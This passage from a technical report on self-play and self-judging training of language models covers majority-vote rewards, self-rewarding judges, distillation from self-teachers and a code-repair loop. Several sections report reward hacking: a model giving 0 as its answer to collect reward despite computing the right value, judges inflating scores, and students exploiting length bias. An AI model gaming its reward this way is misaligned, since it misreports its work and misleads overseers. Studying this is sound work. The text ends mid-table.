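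A collapsed student may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to other questions, and received the full reward each time. A grader that checked the reasoning would have detected the mismatch.

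### Stopping the labels from moving

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was early stopping. They held out 1% of the hardest set, about 174 problems with true answers, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. This small sample was enough because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Early stopping preserves the gain but doesn't help the student improve past the peak.

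They also took the labels from the original model instead of the current student. The original model voted once on every problem, and those labels stayed fixed throughout training. The student did about as well as with changing labels, and training was much more stable. With fixed labels, answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems whose label is 1. But the student still learns the original model's most common mistakes. R-Zero falls between these arrangements because it fixes the labels within a round and then has the updated solver vote again. This may be why its models declined over several rounds instead of collapsing suddenly.

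The last remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. Ranking the problems by agreement among the original model's answers worked as well as ranking them by true accuracy, and required no labels. The student went through this subset three times without collapsing, and did about as well as one trained with true answers on the full set. However, its reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so it had little left to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this lack of signal may have prevented the reward hacking, and that longer training could still cause a collapse.

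This remedy is hard to use in self-play because a proposer rewarded for difficulty keeps moving the pool towards problems that the student answers inconsistently.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled, and cites evidence that gains can come from spurious rewards or contaminated benchmarks. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which again was stable on MATH and collapsed on the hardest set. But that model belongs to the same family, so a control with a meaningless reward would be more informative.

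### The student as its own judge

A vote can't grade an essay, because no two essays are identical. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the student score its own answers instead. They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed model writes new requests.
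2. The student writes four answers to each request.
3. The student scores every answer three times out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the student trains to prefer the first, using the same form of loss as SPIN.

| Student | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings when judging |
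|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The student became a slightly better judge even though the rounds added no new examples of grading. Its answers also became 2.3 times as long. GPT-4 decided the win rates, and model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the improvement in win rate may come from length. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models when they did their own blind comparison on 50 requests, which is some reassurance. Other skills declined a little between the first and last rows of the table, with accuracy falling from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions.

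The wording of the grading instructions mattered more than either round of training. An earlier version of the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when given the instructions described above, but on only 26.6% when given different instructions for the same 5-point scale.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends the method by training the judge too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes seven answers to each request and judges each answer 11 times. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing its judgements of the same answer and choosing the better ones. These choices provide training pairs for judging, while the scores from the judgements provide training pairs for answering.

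The method also controls length when it forms the pairs, by training the student to prefer the shortest good answer to the longest bad one. For example, if the best answer scores 4.8 and the worst 2.8, then under the last round's setting, answers scoring at least 4.0 count as good and those scoring at most 3.6 count as bad. The win rates below also include a statistical correction for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding | Average length, meta-rewarding |
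|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1,943 characters |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 2,003 |

A student can therefore improve by its own judgement without writing longer answers. The judge was less stable. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though the answers in this test all came from the original model and so hadn't improved. Once nearly every answer scores close to 5, the scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Only the first two rounds trained the judge, and the last two trained the answers alone.

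Later methods are meant to make self-judgement more reliable. *CREAM* (2024) adds a consistency term, which gives a preference less weight when successive versions of the model rank the answers differently. In a test with Llama 3, plain self-rewarding raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 80.2% to 81.0% in one round, but a second round lowered it to 80.7%. With CREAM, the average rose to 81.7% and then 83.4%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical solutions one step at a time, because a single overall score doesn't show where the mistake is.

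### Mistakes that the judge and student share

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own answers above equally good answers from another model. This may do less harm inside a self-play loop than it seems. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is

score = q + c + b + n,

where q is the answer's real quality, c is a bonus for anything in the judge's own style, b is an error that the judge makes about this answer every time, and n is an error that varies from one judgement to the next. If all the answers come from the student and get the same bonus, GRPO removes c when it subtracts the group's mean. Averaging several judgements reduces n. Neither step reduces b.

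The repeated error b is the main danger when the student judges itself. For example, the model that Chauhan and colleagues taught to misread "at most" would approve its own misreading every time. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that using more than 11 judgements per answer left agreement with humans unchanged or reduced it, which suggests that most of the remaining error was no longer random.

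Self-preference matters more when the student's answers compete with the teacher's, because the bonus a judge gives its own answers no longer cancels out. This bias can also distort a benchmark if the judge comes from the same family as one of the models it compares.

Some errors seem common to many model families, so switching to a judge from another family won't remove them. Yu and colleagues tested nine models for three of these errors, using 50 comparisons in which length could mislead a judge, 50 for formatting and 50 for a confident tone. They ran the test with and without a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the particular request.

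| Judge | Accuracy without a rubric | Accuracy with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| RM-R1, a specialised reward model | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Without a rubric, none of these judges did much better than the 0.5 that guessing would give, and some did worse. Yuan and colleagues' student agreed with people on about 80% of ordinary comparisons, but a loop trains the student to produce the unusual answers that its judge gets wrong. So accuracy on ordinary answers probably overstates how reliable a judge will be later in training.

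Rubrics helped every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, and its accuracy on misleading formatting rose from 0.28 to 0.74. A stronger model wasn't always a better judge. With a rubric, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B did better than GPT-5.1 and about as well as a version six times larger. The test is small, with a standard error of about four points on each average, so only the larger differences mean much. The answers were also fixed in advance, whereas a student in training could keep changing its answers until some misled even a judge with a rubric.

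### A frozen copy that can see the source

A frozen copy of the student can't become a more lenient judge as training goes on. But it makes the same mistakes the student made at the start, so it needs some other advantage to be useful. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a document that the student doesn't see. In this report's terms, that judge is a self-teacher.

The proposer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes an open-ended task, such as a long question or a plan. The judge reads the same material and writes a rubric for the task. The student sees only the task and has to find the information by searching. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not, and the basic reward is the share of criteria met. Checking whether an answer gives a date stated in the article is much easier than finding that date, so the judge can be useful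 without being a stronger model.

Two safeguards supplement the rubric. The judge rejects tasks that don't name identifiable people or things, or that have little to do with the source. A length penalty leaves the reward unchanged up to a soft limit on the answer's length, then multiplies it by a factor that falls smoothly almost to zero at a hard limit. An answer that meets four of six criteria would earn 0.67, but if its length were halfway between the limits, the penalty would cut that to about 0.33.

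Kwan and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds, and the models' average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points. The results were close to those of models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts with rubrics written by much stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini, which took no part in training, graded the benchmark answers.

Removing either safeguard from the training of the Qwen3 model eventually undid the progress:

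| Version | Average after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full method | 43.1 |
| Without checks on the tasks | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that didn't use the source. Removing the length penalty led the student to write longer and longer answers. It eventually shortened its reasoning to make room for them, and training collapsed. Both versions had performed about as well as the full method for two rounds, so a shorter experiment would have made both safeguards look unnecessary.

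### Does a larger judge train a better student?

The most useful test is to train the same student with weaker and stronger judges and measure its quality with a separate grader. Kwan and colleagues ran a short version of this test. They took their Qwen3 student after one round and trained it for a second with judges of different sizes. They varied the model that wrote the rubrics separately from the model that applied them.

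The student's average stayed between 41.5 and 42.2 when only the size of the model applying the rubrics changed, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with using an 8-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics, using a 4-billion one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion one raised it by only 0.5. The smallest model often left out specific facts from the source, so almost any answer on the topic could meet its criteria. The larger models' criteria required dates, amounts and names.

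This suggests using the teacher to write the rubrics and a cheaper model to apply them. The loop needs one rubric per task but a judgement for every answer, so the savings could be large. However, the experiment trained the student for only 20 steps. It shows which judge gives a better signal at the start, but a student may need much longer to find a judge's weaknesses.

A larger outside judge can also be worse than the student's own judgement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested one round in which a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the training pairs instead of the 8-billion-parameter student. The student's length-corrected win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%, whereas it rose to 27.9% when the student judged itself. The reward model may have done worse because it preferred long answers. Outside judges can still work. SPPO, a method that used an outside reward model with the same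 starting student, reached 38.8%, close to the 39.4% from four rounds of meta-rewarding.

For questions with one short answer, a teacher can solve each problem once, and a program can then compare the student's answers with the teacher's. In Shafayat and colleagues' setup, the student writes 512 answers at every step, so a teacher that graded each one would make 512,000 judgements in 1,000 steps. With the other method, it would only have to solve each of the 17,398 problems once. The student would learn the teacher's mistakes, but the labels would stay the same as the student changed.

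### A judge that keeps learning

Even a good frozen judge may stop being useful once the student's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge alongside the proposer and the solver. The judge is trained on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. To avoid the circularity of meta-rewarding, the judge doesn't choose these pairs itself.

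One kind of pair sets the solver's answer against the proposer's answer to the same task. The solver's should be better, since only the solver trains to answer. In the other kind, the proposer splits a task into smaller parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer should be better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task. If J is the judge's score, y⁺ the answer that should be better and y⁻ the other, the judge trains to reduce

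−log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻)).

The function σ is the same as in SPIN's loss, so the loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens in the right direction.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver over the proposer, but only 21.1% of the labels that favoured the combined answers. Splitting tasks up made the answers worse at first, because the solver wasn't yet good at the parts. From the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the combined answers more than half the time, and later about 70 to 80% of the time. Its agreement with the labels that favoured the solver over the proposer fell to about 66%, as the tasks became hard for both models.

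The proposer and solver began as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After ten rounds, the results were:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | 27.2 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| Judge learns only from solver–proposer pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| Judge learns only from combined answers | 53.7 | 19.6 | 36.6 |
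| Judge learns from both | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

About 70% of the total gain came without training the judge. The frozen judge was a capable off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the student. The loop therefore starts with a teacher that has learned from other people's preference data, although Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as using zero data.

The version with a frozen judge kept up with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method was still improving at round ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that the student had reached the frozen judge's ceiling. But the full method may have pulled ahead because the labels used to train its judge had become accurate, whether or not the frozen judge had reached a ceiling. According to Claude Opus 4.8, only about 55% of those labels were right in the first round, assuming the two kinds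 of pair were equally common. The labels became much better just when the two versions began to diverge.

Both kinds of pair could also train the judge to favour features unrelated to quality. If the label always favours the solver, the judge may learn to reward any trait that distinguishes the solver from the proposer. Combined answers are probably longer as well as better, so the judge may also learn to favour length. Ten rounds contain only 150 updates to the solver, which may be too few for such problems to appear. Models also score the open-ended benchmarks, so part of the gain there could come from a style that models in general tend to score highly.

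### Why a better judge delays reward hacking

A student can find its judge's mistakes by chance during training. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains something that earns an undeserved high score. A student that writes 512 answers per step will produce such an answer about every two steps. Each time, the update makes that kind of answer more likely, so the judge makes the mistake more often in training than it did in testing.

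A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes or gives them smaller rewards. Real improvement, meanwhile, usually becomes harder as the student uses up the easy gains. Suppose that real improvement initially adds g points per step to the student's score, that this rate halves every h steps, and that exploiting the judge adds a steady e points per step. Exploitation becomes the faster way to gain reward after

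T = h × log₂(g/e) steps.

With g = 1, h = 100 and e = 0.1, this happens after about 330 steps. A better judge that halves e delays it to about 430 steps, and a judge ten times harder to exploit delays it to about 660, only twice as long. The delay grows with the logarithm of the judge's quality and is unlimited only if nothing can be exploited.

In real training, the student follows both routes at once, and an exploit can stop working, as when a penalty keeps longer answers from earning higher scores. But the model explains why the early rounds can be misleading. Kwan and colleagues' unprotected versions seemed to be doing well for two rounds, while the student could still gain by giving better answers. The model also suggests that removing a particular exploit, as the length penalty does, can be more effective than using a moderately stronger judge that still favours length.

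A judge that learns can remove exploits as they appear, as long as its new labels are right. But the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* learned from its own preferences and became worse at telling good answers from bad.

### What a verifier can still do

A verifier applies the same standard throughout training, and the student can't raise its grade by sounding persuasive. Shafayat and colleagues found that a student trained on true answers kept improving on the set where voting collapsed. But a verifier checks only what its designers can specify. A program that compares final answers gives full marks to a wrong argument that reaches the right number, and a test suite can pass a repair that breaks an untested feature. Proof checkers come close to removing this weakness, but they require everything to be written in a formal language.

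Few open-ended tasks have a verifier, but verifiers for other tasks can help train a judge for them. If the pool also contains mathematics or code, the student can make two attempts at a problem, a program can check which is right, and the judge can be trained to score that attempt higher. These labels stay accurate however much the student changes, unlike the early labels in J-Zero. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings in a similar way before their loop began. They kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with the human ranking.

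How much this would help depends on whether skill at judging mathematics carries over to judging other writing. Yuan and colleagues' judge improved slightly without new examples of grading, which suggests that some skills transfer. But a judge could learn to catch every arithmetic error and still prefer long, confident essays, because nothing in the mathematics would correct that preference.

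## Turning the teacher's help into training updates

A grade is one number for a whole rollout. A teacher can give much more information, either by writing a solution for the student to imitate or by reading the student's own attempt and giving a probability for every possible next token. How the trainer turns this help into changes to the student's weights affects how much the student forgets and whether it can surpass the teacher.

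### Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which still works on problems where all the student's attempts fail. But the student only practises continuing text the teacher wrote. At test time it has to continue its own text, and one unusual step can lead to a situation the training didn't cover. Fine-tuning also pushes the student towards the teacher's wording and layout, whether or not they help, and this can damage other skills.

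Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. The model's success rate was 62.9% before fine-tuning, 34.1% after fine-tuning on correct sequences of actions, and 66.9% after fine-tuning on its own successful attempts instead. Both sets of examples showed tasks done successfully, so the results probably differed because the model's own attempts were closer to what it would write anyway.

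As with SPIN, a student that only imitates the teacher can at best equal it, but filtering the teacher's solutions raises this limit. If the teacher solves a problem in four of ten tries and a verifier removes the six failed attempts, the student imitates only correct solutions and could become more reliable than the teacher on that problem.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch because the student trains on its own rollouts, and each update moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher only reads the student's rollouts, which costs less than writing solutions of the same length. However, the trainer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide in full. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

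With S(v) and T(v) for the student's and teacher's probabilities of token v, a common objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ S(v) log(S(v)/T(v)),

summed over all possible tokens and averaged over the positions in the rollout. The forward version swaps S and T, so it weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability instead of the student's.

Suppose the student has just made a mistake and only three tokens could come next. The model converts each token's score into a probability, and the last two columns of the table show how strongly each objective pushes that score up or down.

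| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| "wait" | 0.02 | 0.60 | +0.09 | +0.58 |
| "also" | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |

The reverse KL divergence is 0.90 and the forward KL divergence is 1.73. Minimizing either one makes "so" less likely, but minimizing reverse KL raises "also" as much as "wait", even though the teacher gives "wait" 30 times the probability that the student does. With reverse KL, the student's low probability for "wait" weakens the correction.

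Reverse KL has a practical advantage because the trainer can estimate it from tokens the student wrote. The reward for each token is log T(v) − log S(v), which is −1.10 for "so", +3.40 for "wait" and +0.22 for "also". The average reward, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.90, the negative of the divergence. This resembles reinforcement learning with a reward at every token, but the student writes "wait" only once in 50 tries, so it rarely gets the +3.40 reward.

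*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared forward and reverse KL on competition mathematics, using a self-teacher that could read part of a correct solution. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 66.0% with forward KL and 60.4% with reverse KL. With a third objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, it scored 18.0%, slightly below its starting point of 19.5%. But *On-Policy Self-Training* obtained good results with a skewed form of the same divergence, so the ranking probably depends on the rest of the method.

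On-policy distillation should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning, since the update is zero wherever the two models agree. A self-teacher agrees with its student especially often. In Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the teacher's first choice differed from the student's token less than about 7% of the time. But forgetting still occurs. *On-Policy Self-Training* trained a small Gemma 4 model on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics together. Its average on four other benchmarks rose by 0.8 points, but its score on one of them, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 56.5% to 51.6%. Without the common-sense problems, that score rose to 64.1%, so the result depends on the mix of problems as well as the form of the update.

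Both versions of the KL divergence reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. On-policy distillation from a fixed outside teacher therefore trains the student to match the teacher rather than surpass it, and if training succeeds completely, the student also reproduces the teacher's errors.

### Adding rewards to the teacher's solutions

Distillation alone never rewards the student for outperforming the teacher. Reinforcement learning does, but it stalls when every attempt fails. Several methods combine the two, including the code-repair method of Liang and colleagues, which uses both demonstrations and rewards.

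LUFFY, a 2025 method, puts a teacher's solution into the same GRPO group as the student's rollouts. Suppose a group contains seven rollouts from the student and one correct solution from the teacher:

| Student successes out of 7 | Advantage of the teacher's solution | Advantage of each student success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
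| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

The teacher's solution influences the student most when the student has nothing else to learn from. As the student improves, that influence fades, and a different correct solution receives the same reward as the teacher's. The student can therefore become more reliable than the teacher on problems where it finds its own solutions.

The student may learn little from tokens in the teacher's solution to which it assigns very low probability. If the objective weights each token by the student's own probability x, a token with x = 0.001 gets only 1/900 of the gradient weight of one with x = 0.9. LUFFY replaces x with x/(x + γ), where γ is a small constant. With γ = 0.1, the fraction rises to about 1/9, so unfamiliar steps, which are often the ones worth learning, have much more effect on the update.

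ReLIFT, also from 2025, needs solutions to fewer problems than LUFFY does. It trains the student mainly with reinforcement learning, sets aside the questions that the student fails in every attempt, and periodically fine-tunes the student on correct solutions to them.

This should also limit forgetting, because ReLIFT trains on outside text only on problems where the student's own attempts provide no update. However, solutions to problems the student can't solve are probably the least like its own writing, so each may change its weights more than an average demonstration would. The student depends on the teacher for the hardest problems until its own attempts begin to succeed, but it can surpass the teacher on everything else.

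### Teachers made from the student

Experiments with self-teachers, where the student's own model acts as the teacher, test whether a stronger model is needed. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, no outside model scores the student's tokens, but the self-teacher read a reference solution, which is outside information. Other self-teachers read feedback, and some read only text that the student's own model produced.

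SDPO, a 2026 method for self-distillation from feedback, uses the first two kinds of information. Its teacher is the student model given either the correct answer or feedback from the environment, such as the result of running a program. The teacher then assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the student's original attempt, so an error message can change the student's choices at particular tokens instead of only lowering the score of the whole attempt.

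In *SeOPD*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of information using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which can either reason at length before answering (its thinking mode) or answer directly. The table gives its accuracy when answering directly.

| What the self-teacher reads | Science questions | Tool use | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.5% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
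| The correct answer (SDPO) | 73.9% | – | – |
| Feedback from the environment (SDPO) | – | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| An answer that agrees with the student's majority | 50.0% | 63.5% | 52.9% |
| The student's own reasoning (SeOPD) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 56.4% |

The last coding score comes from the paper's main results, while its comparison of methods gives 61.4%. By either figure, the student improved without outside information. But access to the correct answer added another 13 points on science questions, so results from a self-teacher that reads correct answers are poor evidence that a loop can work without outside help.

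### When nothing outside the student is correct

*On-Policy Self-Training* gives the cleanest test of a self-teacher without known answers. The self-teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Either the self-teacher or a frozen copy of the original model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. The student sees only the question, while the self-teacher reads all three. On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 2-billion-class Gemma 4 model improved from 37.5% to 47.7% when answering directly. Changing what the teacher read gave these results:

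| What the self-teacher reads besides the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Reasoning and answer for another question on the same topic | 40.2% |
| The answer only | 44.6% |
| The reasoning only | 45.8% |
| Reasoning and answer | 47.7% |

About 3 of the 10 points therefore needed no extra information. They probably came from averaging the weights, since *On-Policy Self-Training* evaluates the averaged teacher instead of the student. The other 7 came from information about the particular question, and the reasoning was more useful than the answer.

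The form of the update mattered too. With the same self-written data, fine-tuning on the answers raised the average score over three benchmarks from 38.3% to 40.0%, and GRPO with a reward for matching the answers raised it to 39.3%. Giving the teacher the data to read raised it to 45.6%. Some of that lead may come from the averaging, which could also have helped the other two methods.

Distillation from a self-teacher also limited the damage from wrong answers. With the filters off and 75% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the academic test to 33.1%, below the untrained model. Distillation still reached 40.8%, because the self-teacher could give little weight to a wrong answer that conflicted with the model's own knowledge. But the teacher scored about the same with nothing extra to read, so the remaining correct answers apparently helped little.

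Much of the gain may come from knowledge the student could already use in thinking mode. In that mode, the same Gemma model scored 69.9% on this test before self-training and only 71.1% after. Teaching it to answer well without long reasoning saves computation, but it's a smaller achievement than teaching it something new.

### A less accurate teacher that helps

In SeOPD, the student answers a question directly. The teacher is the same model in thinking mode, which writes out its reasoning and then reads it while assigning probabilities to the tokens of the student's answer. The update reduces the average of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the two modes. A penalty keeps the thinking mode close to its original version. Without this penalty, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, so the teacher had none to use.

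The surprising result was in coding. The thinking mode began at 43.1%, below the direct mode's 51.7%, yet training raised the direct mode to 56.4% and the thinking mode to 64.5%. Chen and colleagues argue that the teacher's accuracy matters less than how informative its reasoning is. They measure this by

P(correct answer | question, reasoning) − P(correct answer | question),

where P is the model's probability.

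Reasoning can pass this test even when the teacher usually gets the answer wrong. If the reasoning rules out two of four options but leads the teacher to pick the wrong one of the remaining two, the right answer may still be more probable than before. For coding, a simpler possible explanation is that long reasoning used up the space allowed for an answer. The thinking mode would then fail to finish programs it could otherwise write, and its accuracy would understate its ability.

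Chen and colleagues measured the information gain only on science questions. Whenever the average gain was positive, the direct mode improved. For a model distilled from DeepSeek, the average gain on biology questions was negative, and the direct mode's accuracy fell from 32.6% to 28.8%. The undistilled Qwen3 model was an exception, because its accuracy in biology rose from 28.6% to 36.6% even though its average gain was slightly negative. Chen and colleagues point out that the gain was positive on 65.7% of the training questions, and that a few very negative cases lowered the average. This is plausible, but they switched to a different measure after seeing the result.

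They also show that the later reasoning is increasingly hard for an untrained model to predict, and take this as evidence of new knowledge, but a change in style alone can have the same effect. The accuracy gains are better evidence, although the coding gains appear to be measured on the same 131 problems used for training, graded with hidden tests. Training on code left scores for mathematics and instruction following almost unchanged (the largest loss was 1.6 points), so there was little forgetting, but also little sign that the improvement carried over to those skills.

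When Chen and colleagues replaced the student's reasoning with reasoning from outside models of various sizes, results on science questions changed little, and the student's reasoning was highly competitive. This is evidence against the need for a stronger teacher, but the outside reasoning stayed fixed, while the student wrote new reasoning as it improved. The student model also still assigned the probabilities. A more direct test would be a comparison with ordinary on-policy distillation from a stronger model using the same compute, which the main comparisons in these studies don't include.

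### Freezing or refreshing the teacher

With a self-teacher, the trainer must also decide whether to update the teacher as the student improves. A frozen copy gives stable targets, but it can't use anything the student learns. Yin and colleagues gave a frozen 8-billion-parameter teacher correct solutions and measured the probabilities it assigned to the student's wrong answers. At the end of a wrong answer, it gave an average probability of 94.5% to stopping there. At points where an answer began to correct itself with a word such as "Wait", it gave that word only 22.0%. Access to the correct solution evidently didn't make the teacher good at guiding the student to recover from mistakes.

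Their remedy is to make the updated student the next teacher after every training step. The teacher reads up to 512 tokens from the beginning of a correct solution. The student reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 48.0% with a frozen teacher in the same setup. The student in the earlier *Self-Distilled Reasoner* method reached 30.4%, but that method also places the solution differently in the teacher's prompt. Updating the teacher therefore explains about half of the 35-point gain over that method.

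The student answered in its direct mode, and most of its gain may have come from learning to reason at length in that mode. The untrained model already scored 62.1% in thinking mode, with answers of similar length. Results from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model are better evidence of a real improvement, since its score rose from 56.2% to 62.0% with only slightly longer answers.

Zhou and colleagues at first seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their self-teacher reads no reference solution. Its notes include similar past attempts, the student's lessons from successes and failures, a reflection on the current attempt, and what happened later in that attempt. The student collapsed completely after this teacher had followed it for enough rounds.

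| | ALFWorld | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Up to 30 actions in a text simulator | One long written answer |
| What the teacher reads | Notes made from the student's own experience | The beginning of a correct solution |
| When the teacher is refreshed | After each round of 200 tasks | After each update on 16 problems |
| Length of the run | 10 rounds, 2,000 attempts | 200 updates, 3,200 attempts |
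| Frozen teacher | 68.2% at best, 67.9% at the end | 48.0% |
| Refreshed teacher | 80.3% at round 7, 0% at round 10 | 65.8% after 150 updates, 64.3% after 200 |

Both studies used 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and in both, refreshing the teacher led to a much higher peak, but the results after the peak differed. The mathematics method also became unstable with smaller students. With 4 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 60.0% after 50 updates to 49.6% after 200. With 1.7 billion, accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 30 updates and was down to 1.5% after 100, when the average answer was over 30,000 tokens long, close to the limit. Accuracy later recovered to 21.9% and then fell again.

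Access to correct solutions therefore doesn't prevent a collapse, though it may delay one. In mathematics, the answers grow longer, which suggests how the collapse happens. A teacher that favours rechecking trains the student to check more, and that student then becomes the next teacher. After enough rounds, the student may keep checking until it reaches its length limit.

Yin and colleagues counter this by also training the student on shorter versions of its own answers, which it writes without seeing the solution and which are kept only if they are still correct. This held the 4-billion-parameter model at 61.9% after 200 updates. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also lasted longer, scoring 25.9% after 100 updates, but it fell to 1.5% after 200. The teacher is still needed, because training on the rewrites alone reduced the 8-billion-parameter model to short, mostly wrong answers.

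The risk may be greater in ALFWorld because the teacher's notes also come from the student. If the student gets worse, its notes and the model reading them can deteriorate together. Keeping the old notes isn't a solution. In a separate three-round test, the student reached 67.9% on unfamiliar tasks when Zhou and colleagues refreshed the notes, but 59.7% when they kept the first-round notes.

The solution is a freeze-at-peak rule, under which the teacher follows the student until the student's benchmark score falls below its previous best, then stays frozen at the best version so far. With this rule, the student averaged 76.6% over three seeds and did not collapse. The fully refreshed run peaked at 80.3% before collapsing, but it had only one seed.

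In that run, the score fell from 79.2% at round 4 to 78.1% at round 5, so the rule would have frozen the teacher at its round-4 version, five rounds before the student reached zero. But with ALFWorld's roughly 274 test tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a drop of 1.1 points could easily be noise. A rule that required two consecutive drops would have frozen the teacher only after round 9, when the score was already down to 39.4%. A rule based on the size of the drop might work better, and it should use tasks separate from the final test.

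Another option is to refresh the teacher gradually. In Yin and colleagues' runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, averaging the teacher's weights over past versions gave 64.5% to 65.4%, close to the 66.0% from refreshing at every step. Copying the student every 30 updates gave 60.0%, though that run was still improving when it ended. Updating the teacher more slowly might give trainers more time to notice a problem, but these runs were too short to show whether it prevents a collapse or only delays it.

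To reconcile the two studies, researchers would need to separate the effect of the teacher's update schedule from the effect of what the teacher reads. They could test frozen, gradually updated and fully refreshed teachers on both tasks, with and without correct solutions, using several seeds and training well past the student's peak performance. If correct solutions prevented the collapse in ALFWorld, the main danger would be the student's self-written notes. If the student still collapsed, as the smallest one did in mathematics, the more likely cause would be a teacher that copies the student's habits and then reinforces them.

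## Choosing the teacher: a code-repair run worked through

A student can learn from a self-teacher, which is no stronger than the student, so it isn't obvious how much a separate, stronger teacher adds to a self-play loop. The most direct test so far comes from SWE-growth, the code-repair system of Liang and colleagues. They ran a similar loop with and without a teacher, then swapped in teachers of different strengths.

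### From planted bug to training task

The student is Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters. A second copy becomes the proposer, which the paper calls the injector because it plants bugs. The usual teacher is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size.

The loop starts from 101 resolved issues in 92 code repositories. For each issue, the system applies the developers' fix so that the tests pass, and the injector then breaks the working code. A gate admits the bug only if the intended tests now fail and the other designated tests still pass.

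The student makes four attempts to repair each bug. Unless all four succeed, the teacher also makes four, with the same tools and limits. With s for the student's success rate and t for the teacher's, the rules are:

1. If s = 0 and t ≥ 1/2, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's successful repairs.
2. After fine-tuning, the student tries again. If its new s is above 0, below 1 and below t, the bug goes into GRPO.
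3. Otherwise, the student doesn't train on the bug in that round.

Three invented bugs show how this works:

| Bug | Student | Teacher | Student after fine-tuning | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
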